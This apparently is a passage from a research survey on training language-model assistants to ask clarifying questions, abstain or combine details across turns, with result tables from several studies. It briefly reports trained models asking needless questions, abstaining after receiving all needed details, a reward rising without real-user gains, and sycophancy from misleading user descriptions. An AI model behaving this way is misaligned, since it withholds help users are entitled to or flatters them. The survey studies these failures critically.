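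The team trained three base models with SFT on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then with DPO. Each version of DPO used the same pairs of candidate questions, with different labels. In one version, the labels came from Starling, a reward model trained on millions of judgements of single replies, and in another they came from the simulated next turn. The table shows how well the final answers matched the ones users expected, on an F1 scale from 0 to 100.

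| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with ordinary labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with next-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Changing the labels alone improved results by 4.4 to 5.6 points. However, both candidates in every pair were clarifying questions, so the comparison shows that better labels help a model choose a better question, not that they make it ask when it would otherwise have guessed.

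The simulated users may also have given hints, since they knew the answer they were supposed to want. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have included hints. This could explain why next-turn training improved results even on questions with only one right answer.

Another trained version could either ask or answer directly. With next-turn labels, the Llama 2 model asked more often and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. But its decisions about when to ask agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a model that asked equally often but at random. It did better at recognising when its direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%).

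The scoring rule may encourage unnecessary questions, because it penalizes a question only when it ties with a direct answer. If 97 of 100 users want lemon chicken and three are vegan, suggesting the chicken scores 97%, while asking about diet first can score 100%. The rule then favors asking, even though 97 people have to answer a question that helps only three.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

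Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead than one exchange. Write h for the conversation so far, m for the model's next reply, f for a possible continuation, and g for the user's goal. The reward for the reply is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)],

where E is the average over continuations and R* scores the conversation as a whole. That score adds up how well the final result meets the goal and how engaging a language-model judge finds the assistant, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text. To estimate the average, the team had GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few more turns.

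In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote the code immediately, but the code also removed common words such as "the", which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asked about such choices first. The reply with code scored higher with a judge that rated the helpfulness of each reply without considering later turns. The multi-turn reward was higher for the reply that asked questions, because the simulated user's answers led to working code.

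Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward with SFT, PPO and DPO. The best DPO version outperformed the original model prompted to ask questions. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, accuracy on hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, and documents came slightly closer to the target text. They report an average improvement of 18.5%, but that is relative to low starting scores.

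A second comparison gives stronger evidence about cause. On the document task, the team also trained models with the same reward components applied only to the immediate reply. Those models produced worse documents in longer conversations than models whose reward included future turns. PPO and DPO can therefore teach a model to ask useful questions if the reward counts the questions' later effects.

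The trained model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate test of questions about passages, it asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6% before training. The rate on ambiguous questions rose more, from 16.3% to 52.8%, so the model probably became better at telling the two kinds apart, though a lower threshold for asking could explain part of the change.

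In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with CollabLLM, the original model, or an assistant prompted to ask questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. People who used the assistant prompted to ask questions took longer than both other groups, and one complained of getting "the same questions over and over".

One participant reported that CollabLLM still asked for information they had already given. Its training reward discourages long conversations but has no specific penalty for repeated questions. The participants were paid workers who had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many ordinary users would have lost patience.

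### What a question is worth

A better rule would weigh what a question could change against the trouble of answering it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question a, after conversation h, as

V(a | h) = E[max E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max E(U(y) | h).

Here o is the user's answer, y is the result the assistant produces, and U(y) is how much y benefits the user. Each maximum is over possible results, and the outer average is over possible answers. The value is the expected benefit of the best result after hearing the answer, minus the expected benefit of the best result without it.

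In the earlier invented example, 97 of 100 users prefer lemon chicken to chickpea curry by 1 point, and three vegans would be 50 points worse off with the chicken. If the curry scores zero for everyone, the chicken averages −0.53, so an assistant that doesn't ask should suggest the curry. If it asks, it can suggest chicken to the 97 and curry to the three, for an average of 0.97. Asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience of answering is less than 0.97 points. Once the user has said she is vegan, asking the same question gains nothing, because her answer can't change the best choice of dinner.

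M R and colleagues didn't calculate this value directly. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who had the full description and sometimes ran out of patience. The assistant's reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in its final description.

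They then tested the assistant in a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Compared with the untrained model, it helped people produce images closer to a reference picture, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that an assistant can ask better questions without asking more of them. But every training request had at least one detail missing, so the assistant never practised on a request that needed no questions.

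### Whether training with simulated users helps real ones

Both of those assistants learned from language models that played users, and both helped real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with simulated users doesn't always produce an assistant that helps real people.

Copies of a small Qwen model were trained by reinforcement learning, with only the simulated user changed. One simulator was a model instructed to act as a person. Another was the same model after supervised fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat. Two language-model judges, which could see the user's goal, scored each conversation.

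The team then had 283 people compare the assistants. The one trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, not a detectable improvement, even though its reward had risen during training. The one trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to predictable simulated users, who give the assistant little practice with people who rephrase confusingly or skip a step. Using a larger WildChat simulator produced a clearly better assistant, but using a larger role-playing model did not. On an automatic test, the WildChat simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, where success depends less on adapting to the user.

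CollabLLM and the image assistant may have avoided this problem because the researchers tested them on tasks close to their training, while Suh and colleagues trained on general chat. The source of the reward may matter too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants did better when the reward came from the simulator instead of an outside judge.

### Preference data that include the user

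Asking clarifying questions won't help the vegan user, who has already said she is vegan. The assistant needs training in which facts about the user change which reply is right. Ordinary preference data seldom contain such facts, so in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had a model infer them.

The model, Llama 3.1 405B, took a prompt and two replies and generated a one-sentence description of the kind of person who would prefer one of them. For a prompt about taking brownies to a cake sale, for example, someone who values simplicity might like the shorter reply, while a practical person might prefer the one that also explains packaging. The team added the description that matched the winning reply to the prompt, then trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO to produce that reply. In the earlier notation, the description became part of x.

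The comparison model was trained with ordinary DPO and received the same kind of description only during testing. In one example, it advised a sober user to hire a bartender, a failure very similar to the lemon chicken example. Across three datasets, a language-model judge found that the model trained with descriptions gave the reply better suited to the user in 45.8% of comparisons and the ordinary model did in 26.7%, with the rest tied. The advantage was larger for people whose tastes matched the rejected reply in the original data, which suggests that ordinary DPO works worst for users with unusual tastes.

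The judge agreed with two of the researchers only 62% of the time about which reply suited the user better, so a smaller test with people is a useful check. In that test, eight students wrote 144 descriptions of users' needs and rated the replies. On one dataset, training with descriptions made replies suit users clearly better and answer the question just as well. On the other, the replies suited users slightly better but answered the question slightly less well.

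This is the most direct evidence here that DPO is compatible with attention to the user. It doesn't isolate DPO's effect, because the improved model had also received the descriptions during SFT. Training also didn't include cases in which two users rank the same pair of replies in opposite order. The team tried training on the losing replies with matching descriptions, but this helped little, probably because those replies were worse on average.

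The method also makes over-application more likely. Every training example contained a relevant description, so nothing in training taught the model when to ignore one. An assistant trained this way might well suggest tofu for the vegan user's brother. Balepur and colleagues found that irrelevant descriptions could make the model's answers worse and that misleading ones could make it sycophantic.

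### Rewarding a model for holding back

An assistant can also avoid a wrong guess by declining to answer until it has enough information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and Amazon rewarded this directly in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. They used maths and coding problems whose details arrive over several turns, as in Laban and colleagues' simulations.

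In most training conversations, the model eventually received every detail and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In the others, the conversation ended with details still missing, and the model earned 1 for writing "Abstain". Training began with complete problems and moved to longer conversations as the model improved, because a model that almost never succeeds gets too few rewards to learn from.

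When details were spread over several turns, Qwen3-8B's performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its performance when the same details came in one message. It withheld an answer in 73.4% of conversations that lacked a necessary detail, up from 33.5%. SFT on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro also made it withhold answers more often (49.0%), but left its relative performance over several turns at 62.7%.

The mix of rewards had a large effect. These are the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

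| Share of conversations that rewarded abstaining | Multi-turn performance, relative to one message | Held back when details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model abstain less often than before training. This supports the suspicion from the Tülu 3 tests that rewards for checkable answers teach models to guess. Replacing one in ten conversations was enough to reverse the effect. When half were replaced, the model often abstained even after it had everything it needed, apparently because abstaining is easier to learn than solving the problem.

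These rewards came from a program, so the experiment doesn't test preference training, but it shows how strongly a model's tendency to guess depends on what its reward leaves out. The reward also required only the word "Abstain", so Li and colleagues taught the model to recognise that something was missing, but not to ask for it. The improvement carried over unevenly to other tasks. On API calls, which were not part of the training, Qwen3-8B's relative performance rose only from 49.0% to 53.7%.

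### How a model can learn from its own single-message answers

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses no reward. A model that fails to solve a problem over several turns can often solve it when the details come in one message, so its own answer to that message can serve as the example to copy.

For the first stage, SFT, the team turned school maths problems into conversations that reveal one detail per turn, as Laban and colleagues had done. Until the last turn, each example reply says more information is needed. Early replies are general because the model can't yet tell what is missing, while later ones ask for a particular fact. The wording varies so that the model doesn't just memorise a phrase. The last reply is nearly always a correct solution that the same model wrote when given all the details as a list.

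After this stage the model tends to hold back too much, so the second stage teaches it to answer well once it has everything:

1. The model being trained goes through a conversation and writes its own replies to every message except the last.
2. The original model, which doesn't change, receives the same details as a list and writes an answer.
3. The software runs both models over that answer. At each token, it compares the probabilities the original model gives to the possible next tokens with those from the model being trained, which has the whole conversation as its context.
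4. Training adjusts the second model to bring its probabilities closer to the original model's.

If p and q are the two sets of probabilities at one token and m is their average, the difference to reduce is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

averaged over the tokens of the answer. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole conversation, whereas this method gives the model a correction at every token.

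The table shows accuracy on 103 new maths problems, with ten simulated conversations for each.

| Model | List in one message, before training | Several turns, before training | Several turns, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

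After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. Four of the five kept most of their ability to answer single messages, but the smallest lost 7.6 points on the list version. Unlike the mediator described earlier, the method needs no second model to rewrite the conversation while the assistant is in use.

For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT alone raised accuracy over several turns from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second stage raised it to 71.7%. When the second stage used prewritten replies for the earlier turns instead of the model's own, accuracy reached only 60.0%. The model apparently needed practice at answering after messages like those it would write itself.

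The final model also rarely withheld an answer once it had every detail. Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer at that point in 22.2% of conversations before training and 3.3% afterwards.

### A habit that training can change

Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the models' behaviour, not their capabilities. The main reason to agree is that the model itself wrote nearly all the solutions used in training. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5% of the first-stage problems used a reference solution because the model had produced no correct one. A variant trained without those problems, and with requests for more information that the model wrote itself, still reached 70.1% accuracy over several turns, compared with 71.7% for the original. Training the 3B Llama model to copy the more capable 8B model in the ordinary way cut its accuracy from 39.2% to 30.7%. The quick recoveries after Spectrum Tuning and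 recognition training also suggest that models have abilities they don't use.

Training may have changed more than a habit. The model could already solve a problem when its details were given together, but it may have partly learned during training to combine details from separate messages. The habit is also hard to change with instructions. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to guess and to wait for every value lowered its accuracy from 44.7% to 31.3%, although the same instruction helped Phi-4 and OLMo 2.

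The experiment gives little evidence about whether preference training caused the problem. Neither stage uses preference judgements, and the five models were finished releases, so their difficulty with several turns could have come from any earlier stage of their training. The intermediate versions of OLMo 2 would let a researcher measure the gap before and after preference training, but Chen and colleagues tested only the finished model. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also shows a possible repair without identifying the cause. It uses reinforcement learning, with extra reward for replies that the original model would probably have written if it had received everything in one message.

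The conversations were also simpler than the vegan user's. The simulated user never changed the subject, and every message added something necessary to the problem. In a small test, the user gave false numbers and later corrected them, and accuracy was 69.5%, close to the 71.0% on the same problems without the false numbers. But the model never had to decide whether an earlier remark mattered to a new request. It could learn to use everything the user said, which would work for a maths problem but not for the vegan user's conversation, which moved between oat milk, a landlord and dinner.

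The method also needed more SFT on examples of database queries and API calls before it transferred to those tasks, though fewer than about 200 examples were enough for each model. A program can still check the answers to those tasks. For a dinner suggestion, developers would first need a good reply for the model to copy. They could get one by putting "I'm vegan" and the request for a quick dinner in the same message, and then train the model to give a similar reply when the remark comes two requests earlier. They would also need conversations in which the remark should make no difference, such as one with the brother's request to use up a chicken.
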